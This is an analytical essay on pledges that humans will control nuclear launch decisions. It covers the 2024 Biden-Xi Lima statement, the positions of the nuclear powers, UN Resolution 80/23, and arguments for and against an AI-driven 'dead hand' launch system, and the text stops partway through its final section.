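# Human control over nuclear launch decisions as a test of AI restraint

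## What did the United States and China say in 2024?

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2024) wrote that both men affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence is called the Lima statement below. The two governments had never made such a statement together before.

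The fear is that an algorithm will infer from sensor data that war has begun and launch missiles without human approval. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says governments have found this scenario "relatively easy to disavow". But a disavowal is strong evidence of restraint only if the state was tempted to do what it disavowed. The strength of the evidence from Lima therefore depends on exactly what the two governments said there, and on whether either had wanted to give AI that power.

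### The meeting and the road to it

Biden and Xi talked for 90 minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). They had met twice before as presidents, in Bali in 2022 and at Woodside, California, in 2023. Nobody expected a fourth meeting, because Donald Trump had just won the US election and would take office in January. Officials told reporters three days before the meeting not to expect a long list of outcomes, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The officials discussed AI and nuclear forces, but did not suggest that a statement would link the two.

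The United States had wanted such a statement since at least June 2023, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. His proposal was much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use the weapons.

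The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, the American delegation included officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Watson listed no defence ministry for either side and did not mention nuclear weapons. The day before the talks, a US spokesperson had declined to confirm that nuclear command would be a priority, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) later reported that the talks were not believed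 to have covered nuclear decision-making.

Four people who attended the Geneva talks told The Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Around the time of the talks, an analyst named Zhao told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China's policy community favoured keeping humans in the loop, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership in Beijing. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted that as late as September 2024, China declined to sign a document with similar nuclear wording at a summit in Seoul.

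Two months later Xi agreed. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, he would not explain, saying only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

### The Chinese wording

The U.S. and Chinese governments issued separate summaries, called readouts, that differ slightly. Biden and Xi did not sign a common text.

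In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed the need" for human control, whereas in the White House's account they affirmed it. The rest of the clause is identical in English. The ministry's readout omits the White House's next sentence, in which the leaders called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". It also omits the White House's language about addressing the risks of AI systems and making them safer.

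A few hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restored the omitted wording in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account by its spokesperson. The account includes the caution on military AI, uses the verb "affirmed", and lists the nuclear sentence among the "common understandings" reached at the meeting. The earlier omission therefore looks like shortening rather than disagreement, although the shorter version had the status of the official readout.

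The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, for the state news agency Xinhua, follows the short version. Its nuclear clause ends a long sentence about AI governance: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (roughly, humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons). Xinhua's English service went further, reporting in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) that the leaders want "human control, instead of AI".

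The nuclear sentence in the White House readout and the ministry's English readout does not mention AI. The spokesperson's longer account mentions AI only in the second half of the sentence, which is about military technology. All three put the nuclear clause in a paragraph about AI, so the subject is clear. But taken literally, "human control" rules out control by any machine, even a crude electrical trigger with no AI, whereas Xinhua's gloss rules out only control by AI. The literal wording is the better guide because both governments issued it.

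### What kind of act it was

The Lima statement is a political affirmation of a need, which is weaker than a promise to meet it. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an undertaking counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. Documents that carry only "political or moral weight" do not qualify, and the regulation gives the Cold War's Helsinki Final Act as an example. Neither readout suggests an intention to create legal duties.

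Non-binding agreements can still create moral and political incentives to comply, and can set out the terms of a later binding deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. But the two sides agreed to very little in Lima that they could comply with. They did not define "control" or "decision", and they agreed on no inspections, exchange of information, deadline or penalty. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether the incoming Trump team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

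The missing definitions matter. If a government built a system that fires by itself once officers have switched it on in a crisis, most readers would say that the Lima statement rules it out. But the government could answer that a human controlled the decision when the system was switched on. The statement also doesn't specify which human must have control, so a president, a general given authority in advance (predelegation) or a submarine captain would satisfy it.

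Later descriptions have tended to overstate what the two countries said in 2024. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (February 2026), Sullivan said that the two countries would ensure, as a matter of policy, that the launch decision would "never be handed over to an AI". The Times described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which covers far more than the launch decision. Perry World House more accurately says that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI launch.

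The Lima statement is closer to a confidence-building measure than to arms control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) defines such a measure as a voluntary, non-binding step that reduces opacity and helps rivals communicate. Lonergan applies the term to the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. The Lima statement did less than either, since it gave neither side a new channel or any information about the other's systems. Trump and Xi returned to the theme in 2026. Most recently, in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

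### "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that"

A reporter asked Sullivan, who had negotiated the Lima statement, how imminent the threat was. He answered that he was not suggesting anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and added, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." He described a "long-term strategic risk" that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI would be unable to agree on basically anything in either field. On this account, the statement was meant to start a habit of agreeing, not to stop an existing programme. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons was a good place because it was so straightforward.

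Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already said in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear".

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, grants that the statement may sound like low-hanging fruit but argues that there is no such fruit with Beijing. He writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS it took nearly a year. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) refers to "a year of grinding diplomacy". The long negotiation suggests that the concession may not have been an easy one for China.

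Sullivan attributes the long negotiation to Chinese officials' distrust, on principle, of American risk-reduction proposals, and to Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies, which meant that agreeing with Washington would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow. Both reasons are diplomatic and unrelated to any wish to automate launch. The long negotiation is therefore good evidence that China was reluctant to be seen agreeing with the United States, but not that it was giving up a military option. This account also comes only from the American side, from an official with good reason to present the result as hard won.

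### From sensor to launch

Following a nuclear order from beginning to end shows how much the sentence covers. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the American version as perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The steps below are for an American response to incoming missiles, and come from that primer and the service's companion account of the president's authority to launch.

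1. Detection. Infrared satellites spot missile launches around the world, and ground radars track missiles that may be heading for the United States.
2. Assessment. A warning system combines the data to judge whether an attack is really under way. It draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, which guards against a fault in one kind of sensor.
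3. Advice. The secretary of defense and the country's senior military leaders brief the president on an emergency call, describing the attack and explaining the options. A military aide carries prepared war plans in a case, the "football".
4. Use decision. The president chooses whether to use nuclear weapons, and which option. Neither Congress nor the military has to concur, and neither can overrule the order. This is the link that the Lima statement covers.
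5. Authentication. The president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".
6. Transmission. The order goes out to bombers, submarines and missile silos. The links include satellites hardened to work through an attack and aircraft that relay messages to submarines.
7. Firing. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has the weapons for the chosen option prepared and launched.

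A long-range missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, every step has to happen within that time, and some analysts think he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. But a president can wait, because submarines might survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. The time limit also need not apply in a war that escalates slowly, or one in which the United States uses nuclear weapons first.

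The wording agreed in Lima covers only one of the seven steps. A state could automate its sensors, threat assessment, menu of options and message traffic and still truthfully say that a human decides. The United States had adopted a broader policy in 2022, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, but China did not commit to that policy.

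### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automated weapons lean on three stock phrases. What separates them is what happens when the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. The American decision to use nuclear weapons works this way. Missiles stay in their silos until the president orders a launch, even if warning computers indicate an attack with high confidence.

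With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself unless a person watching it steps in. A nuclear version might detect an attack, pick a response and send the launch order after three minutes unless an officer cancels it. Operators of the non-nuclear Patriot air defence system can similarly set it to intercept incoming missiles automatically.

With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is running. In the nuclear case, automatic launch, leaders in a crisis might switch on a device that fires by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital.

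The first arrangement is clearly consistent with the Lima statement, and the last is barely consistent with it. Biden and Xi did not settle whether three minutes and a cancel button, as in the middle arrangement, amount to "human control over the decision," and reasonable officials could disagree about it.

### The question Lima leaves

One of the two main explanations for why states would forgo automatic launch is its low military utility, or how much it improves their ability to deter, coerce or fight compared with the alternatives. If automatic launch adds little to what surviving submarines and a reachable president already provide, a state loses almost nothing by forgoing it.

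Stigma is a shared judgement that a weapon or practice is unacceptable in itself. It discourages use even where use would help, so its clearest sign is a state that holds back from a weapon or practice it wants.

The two rivals may have agreed because neither was giving anything up. Sullivan's remark suggests this, and the slow negotiation is only weak evidence against it. But the remark shows only that he saw no imminent plan to automate launch. A government might have no such plan because the idea is useless to it, because its officers find the idea abhorrent, or because it fears a false alarm, and what Sullivan told reporters in Lima doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

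## What have the nuclear powers promised, and how have they voted?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly, in one form or another, that humans will keep control of their nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Of the nine, six voted against it and three abstained.

No state withdrew a pledge when it voted, and four repeated theirs. The votes differ from the pledges partly because the resolution called for more than the pledges cover. Some governments have promised only that a person will make the final choice, and others that people will control the steps around it.

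### Seven pledges and two silences

In January 2021, almost four years before the Lima statement, a US government commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The fact sheet, which the association last reviewed in July 2026, also collects what governments have said since. The association sees a "broad but loose consensus" for keeping a human in the loop, but no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

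Several of the statements come from meetings of members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), who hold periodic conferences to review it. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The table gives each state's broadest statement and its vote in December 2025.

| State | Broadest pledge | What it covers | Standing | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
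| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy; a statute declares a narrower policy | Against |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint working paper, August 2022 | Political control of the weapons at all times; all critical actions before and after a decision | Government policy | Against |
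| France | Joint working paper, August 2022 | All critical actions before and after a decision | Government policy | Against |
| Russia | National report to the 2026 NPT review | A "decisive role" for human judgement in nuclear weapons generally | Political statement | Against |
| China | Lima statement, November 2024 | The use decision | Political affirmation | Abstained |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Political statement | Abstained |
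| Pakistan | Endorsement of the Seoul *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | All critical actions before and after a decision | Non-binding summit text | Abstained |
| Israel | None on the association's list | – | – | Against |
| North Korea | None on the association's list | – | – | Against |

None of these is a treaty obligation. A government could drop its pledge tomorrow without breaking one.

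### The three-power formula

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the NPT review conference. They committed themselves to human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In the American chain from sensor to launch, "informing" covers assessing an attack and advising the president, while "executing" covers authenticating the order, transmitting it and firing the weapons.

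Suppose a program merges radar and satellite data and reports that 200 missiles are on their way. The Lima statement puts no limit on such a program. Under the 2022 formula, people must control and be involved in that assessment if the government considers it critical. But the formula doesn't define "critical", and "involvement" might only mean that an officer watches a screen.

Read literally, the three-power formula regulates what happens before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, and presupposes, but does not require, that a person makes that decision. The Lima statement does require it, but covers nothing else. A state that wanted to rule out machine control of the whole chain would need to make both commitments.

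Britain comes close to that. Its defence AI strategy of June 2022 promises that, however the country uses AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" partly settles which human must have control, a question Biden and Xi left open. A general or a submarine captain acting alone would not obviously qualify.

The American commitment has the most demanding wording. The Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, promised to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions in both starting and ending nuclear use. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person in the loop must authorise the attack, so a system that launches after three minutes unless an officer cancels would break American policy, even if it satisfied the Lima statement.

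The Trump administration has kept the policy but changed the wording slightly. In its national report of May 2026 for the next NPT review, it promised that "in all cases" a human would stay in the loop, both when officials inform the president's decisions and when they carry them out. It dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". On a strict reading, the older text requires a person in every critical action, while the newer one could allow just one person somewhere in each stage. This was probably not a deliberate retreat, because the administration had joined Britain and France in repeating the full 2022 formula in October 2025.

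The only statute on the association's list is also American. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets US defence policy, states that AI should not weaken the principle that it takes "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Building a missile silo that fires without a crew when a valid order arrives would be contrary to that policy. But the clause covers only how a decision is carried out and, like the three-power formula, assumes that the president has made it. Congress also wrote the clause as a statement of policy, using the word "should", rather than as a prohibition. A future president who wanted to automate part of the chain would have to explain himself to Congress, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the clause against him.

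### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

In its 2026 report to the NPT review, Russia says (in an unofficial machine translation) that it ensures a "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This is vaguer than "control over the decision", because the engineers and generals who design an automatic system and choose when to switch it on could also be said to play a decisive role.

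In an earlier submission to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. So Russia accepts the principle as long as each state can decide for itself what the principle requires.

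In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China said that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control. This commitment is broader than the Lima statement because it covers whole systems, but the sentence does not single out nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement remains the clearer nuclear pledge.

India has taken much the same position as the Lima statement without signing anything. In November 2025 its delegate told a UN committee that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons. Three months later Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that decisions regarding these weapons "will remain under human control".

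In a submission to the UN, Pakistan said that it supports the principle of "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The appeal reads as if it came from a state without nuclear weapons, although Pakistan has them. Yet Pakistan had already endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, which repeats the three-power formula almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, counts 60 countries that have endorsed the text, including the United States, Britain and France.

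China may have refused to sign the blueprint in Seoul for reasons other than its words about informing and executing nuclear decisions. The blueprint dealt with military AI in general, and China may have objected to other parts of it or to joining the other signatories.

Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear powers that have not promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise who will decide to fire them. North Korea openly acknowledges its weapons, but its 2022 nuclear law provides for an "automatic" strike if an enemy attacks its command system, and is at best ambiguous about who or what would launch it.

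### Resolution 80/23

Mexico wrote the resolution, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it. Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and took the draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a vote.

The final text of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, title shortened) has four operative paragraphs.

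1. It "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into operation. The policies should state that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also tell relevant forums how they implement them, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
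3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

Despite the verb it uses, a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation that creates no legal duty. But it is much broader than the Lima statement. The first paragraph covers all of NC3 and omits the word "critical", which gives the three-power formula its flexibility. The second calls for publication and some account of practice, neither of which Biden and Xi offered each other. Of everything in the resolution, the second paragraph's clause on autonomous initiation comes closest to directly rejecting automatic launch.

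The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges other states to make "similar explicit declarations". It credits the informing-and-executing formula to France and Britain but not to the United States, which had endorsed the same words in 2022. Mexico was thus presenting four of the nuclear powers as examples, though none of them supported the resulting text.

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). A month later the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First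 Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained in both votes, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The other abstentions came mostly from America's allies. In the committee, all 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. Iceland and Luxembourg probably abstained because they did not want to vote against the three nuclear powers in their alliance, or against a principle that those powers say they share, rather than because they have reservations about human control over nuclear launch. Australia, another American ally, voted in favour.

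### The reasons states gave

Three delegations that spoke for or against the draft complained that it dwelt on the dangers of AI and neglected the benefits. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on the day of the committee vote, France said on behalf of itself, the United States and Britain that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. Without elaborating, the three governments then restated their 2022 commitment in full.

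The complaint has some basis, but it is a weak reason for voting no. The draft's one paragraph on opportunities concerns AI as a tool for disarmament, such as for verifying it, and the text does not mention that AI might make warning systems more reliable. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate on 30 October, Australia's delegate also wanted more balance but still supported the draft as a "demand signal" for human control. Switzerland voted yes with a similar reservation. Japan cited the need to balance risks against opportunities and abstained.

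The complaint also doesn't explain the separate vote on the fourth paragraph, which only put the subject on the next year's agenda. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and Israel voted against that paragraph too, joined by Argentina and Burundi. Japan voted for it. This suggests that the opponents objected to the General Assembly discussing the matter at all, not just to the balance of this text.

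Russia's delegate told the committee that separating the nuclear uses of AI from wider questions of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He also called the draft premature because states had not agreed on what AI or human control meant. Without shared definitions, he said, any commitment would be "speculative" and open to varied interpretations. Russia intended to vote no and urged others to do the same.

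The point about definitions is fair, and it applies equally to the Lima statement. It also applies to Russia's own report to the NPT review a few months later, which promised a "decisive role" for human judgement without defining the phrase.

Another explanation for the American vote on the nuclear resolution needs care because it draws on a statement about a different text. At the same session, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which the United States strongly opposed. The American *Explanation of vote* on that resolution said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with the same outlook.

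That may well be the reason, but the delegation did not give it for its vote on the nuclear text. On 3 November, when its delegate explained American votes on nuclear resolutions, he referred the committee to the joint statement that France had read out for several of them. Hostility to UN control over AI also cannot explain the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the broader resolution.

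India's explanation was the most detailed of any abstainer's. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Indian delegate affirmed that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises questions". He said India did not support the text because the subject was complex, some of its concepts lacked a common interpretation, AI might improve command systems, and "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". India was thus willing to rule out machines making the decision but wanted to leave the rest of nuclear command open to AI, which is roughly the line the Lima statement draws.

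Pakistan's abstention is harder to reconcile with its own statements. On 30 October its delegate explained Pakistan's position on nine other drafts without mentioning this one. In the committee, Pakistan voted for the preamble's most alarming paragraph, which warns that AI errors and "hallucinations" could lead to accidental nuclear use, but abstained on the resolution as a whole. Neither Israel nor North Korea mentioned the draft when they explained other votes that day.

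The sponsors had tried hard to win the nuclear powers' support, but their concessions on wording evidently did not meet the main objection. Mexico's delegate assured the committee that the draft had no budgetary cost and proposed no new mechanism or process. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had given up much of its ambition in the search for agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

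### The 2026 meetings

RSIS regards the resolution as a key platform for continued dialogue on the human role in nuclear command. At present that platform is an item on the provisional agenda, and discussion there depends more on the nuclear powers taking part than on another majority vote. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more guarded. It describes the resolution as a cautious step towards risk reduction, held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states.

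The 2026 NPT review conference was a chance to bridge that divide, because the five recognised nuclear powers attend it alongside most other governments. Three of the five had made new written statements before it began: the American promise of a human in the loop "in all cases", the Russian reference to a "decisive role", and a French report that cited the 2022 commitment under a heading on control and the decision to use nuclear weapons. A shared sentence no stronger than the Lima statement should have been achievable.

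The conference ended without consensus on a final document and failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Because NPT reviews work by consensus, a dispute over any subject can block the whole text, so the failure is weak evidence that anyone objected to human control. But the five have still never made the pledge together. The Future of Life Institute noted in early 2025 that a long-running dialogue on nuclear risk sponsored by the same five governments did not cover AI in nuclear weapons either.

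The most recent call for human control came from states without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolition under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, ended the treaty's first review conference. They called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about introducing AI into command systems, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that it had still influenced the nuclear powers. She cited a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French law on compensation for test victims, but neither concerns control over launch decisions.

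## What would a state gain by letting a machine launch?

A nuclear power that promises human control gives something up only if automatic launch would have been useful to it. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that it cannot escape retaliation, but an arsenal run by people might fail to retaliate. A decapitation strike could kill the leaders before they give an order, missiles could arrive before anyone has time to decide, or the officers who receive the order could refuse it. In principle, automatic launch would remove all three weaknesses.

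### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the best-known Western case for such a machine, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force.

Lowther and McGiffin worry about what they call attack-time compression. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expect newer Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it again. Some cruise missiles are hard to detect by radar because of their shape and because they fly low. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre on the way to their targets. An engineer they quote from RAND, an American research institute, says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike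 six minutes after launch. An attack could also hit the command system first, which would leave the president without the time or means to respond.

Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide how to respond before an attack rather than during it, and that AI then select and send the order. A president might approve one war plan for an attack on missile silos and another for an attack on cities. If an attack came months later, the program would identify which kind it was and send the matching order. Lowther and McGiffin stress that their proposal goes well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because in their design "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment".

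Even if the president chose a response to each type of attack in advance, the program would determine whether a real event was an attack and, if so, what type. That weakens the argument a supporter could make that a human still controls the decision.

The text is more cautious than the title. Lowther and McGiffin list AI as the last of four options. The others are a stronger second strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is coming, and new missiles near Russia and China. The missiles would put those countries under the same time pressure and might push them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI is "no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They also note that a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, whereas nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They write that the United States' choice among the four options is not their primary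 concern.

Critics responded quickly. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, wrote that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that the critics had attacked a straw man, and admitted that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers. He kept the main argument and added two more. First, he argued that people expect perfection from AI but not from humans, who make mistakes under stress and give in to groupthink. The United States has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of safeguards rather than flawless individuals, he wrote, and could surround an AI system with safeguards too. Second, he argued that Russia and China have no "moral qualms" about automation and might force the United States to follow them. He still expected any decision to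 come only after several technologies had matured.

Lowther and McGiffin have since argued in another article that America needs a dead hand "more than ever". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites both articles as the case for using such a system to deter a nuclear attack on the United States.

### If the leaders are dead

Nuclear powers have worried about decapitation since the 1950s and have found several ways to retaliate without a living president or prime minister. Most of these spread authority among people whom an enemy cannot kill all at once.

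Under American law, the presidency passes first to the vice president, then to the leaders of Congress, then to the cabinet. When most of these people gather in one place, as they do for the president's annual address to Congress, at least one of them stays away. Succession on its own is slow, because someone has to find the survivor, confirm that everyone higher in the order is dead, and connect the new president to the military.

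Airborne command posts help launch orders reach the forces. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force kept at least one command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board who could pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. Russia has Il-80 aircraft for a similar purpose, according to *Insurance against apocalypse* in SB News, a Belarusian state newspaper.

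Predelegation removes the need to find a successor. Documents declassified decades later show that in the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. However, a commander might use the authority too early. The government must also trust the commander in peacetime, when the authority exists without an attack to justify it.

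Britain has the simplest arrangement. It always keeps at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles on patrol. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, and the letter stays sealed in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. By most accounts, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

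The letters are close to what Lowther and McGiffin want from a machine, since a leader chooses the response in advance and the choice still stands after the leader dies. But a naval officer, rather than a program, judges whether the conditions have been met. The officer can also take days to decide, because the submarine's location is secret.

This makes submarines the most important of the alternatives. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an analysis on a commentator's blog, reduces a peacetime surprise attack to the two hard tasks of finding a handful of submarines at sea and hitting everything else before it can fire. An attacker who misses even one submarine still faces its full load of missiles. For a country with such submarines and officers who can order them to fire, an automatic system would help only if all those officers were dead or cut off while the weapons and the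 machine still worked. This could happen, but an attacker could hardly plan on it.

### If there are only six minutes

A missile flying at Mach 5 at high altitude, or about 1.5 kilometres a second, covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes. Russia would have to fire it from a ship, submarine or aircraft near the American coast. From there it could reach Washington in that time, but not the American missile silos, which are much further inland. The six-minute figure is therefore a good reason to worry about decapitation, but not to think that an enemy could destroy the American arsenal before anyone had time to react.

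A short warning time also matters only if a state has to fire before the warheads land. It must launch missiles in silos before then or lose them, but submarines at sea can still fire the next day.

Lowther and McGiffin know this, and the first option on their list is a second-strike force strong enough to survive a surprise attack. They admit that it could deter an enemy who might otherwise think faster weapons had made a first strike worthwhile. They object that many Americans would die in the first strike, that the leaders might die too, and that the United States would have to depart radically from a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. For example, it might have to put missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos.

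A machine that retaliates within seconds doesn't stop the warheads already on their way, so the deaths they cause are not a reason to prefer a machine to a human. The machine saves lives only if it deters the attack, or if the missiles it launches destroy weapons that the enemy has held back for later.

Automation also shortens only part of the process. A program can choose a war plan faster than a president can, but it cannot react to a stealthy cruise missile until a sensor detects it. Lowther and McGiffin hope that AI will improve detection too, which is plausible, but AI could do that while a human kept the launch decision.

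### If somebody refuses

People may refuse to carry out an order. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) recounts an example from a book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command. Probably in the 1970s, the command centre of the Soviet missile forces mistakenly sent out an order to prepare missiles for launch. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The other divisions recognised the order as an error.

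Nearly every unit failed to act on a properly transmitted order, which would alarm a planner who wants certain retaliation, though almost anyone else would think the system had worked. Using a machine instead would have removed both the disobedience and the judgement behind it. No design can remove the disobedience and keep the judgement unless it can tell a mistaken order from a real one.

Refusal also probably does not weaken deterrence much. Suppose half of all submarine commanders would refuse to retaliate against an attacker's cities. If each decided independently, an attacker facing four submarines would have only a one in sixteen chance that all four refused, which is too low for any sane government to start a nuclear war.

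Refusal is a bigger problem for a ruler whose officers dislike him, because he cannot expect them to decide independently or to avenge him. It is also a bigger problem for a state that threatens to strike first, because everyone can see that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make such threats more believable, whereas Lowther and McGiffin have retaliation in mind.

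### Which states would gain most

To retaliate after an attack, a state needs weapons that survive and an order that reaches them. The chance of retaliation is the probability that the weapons survive multiplied by the probability that the order reaches them, which is why the benefit of letting a machine launch varies so much. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

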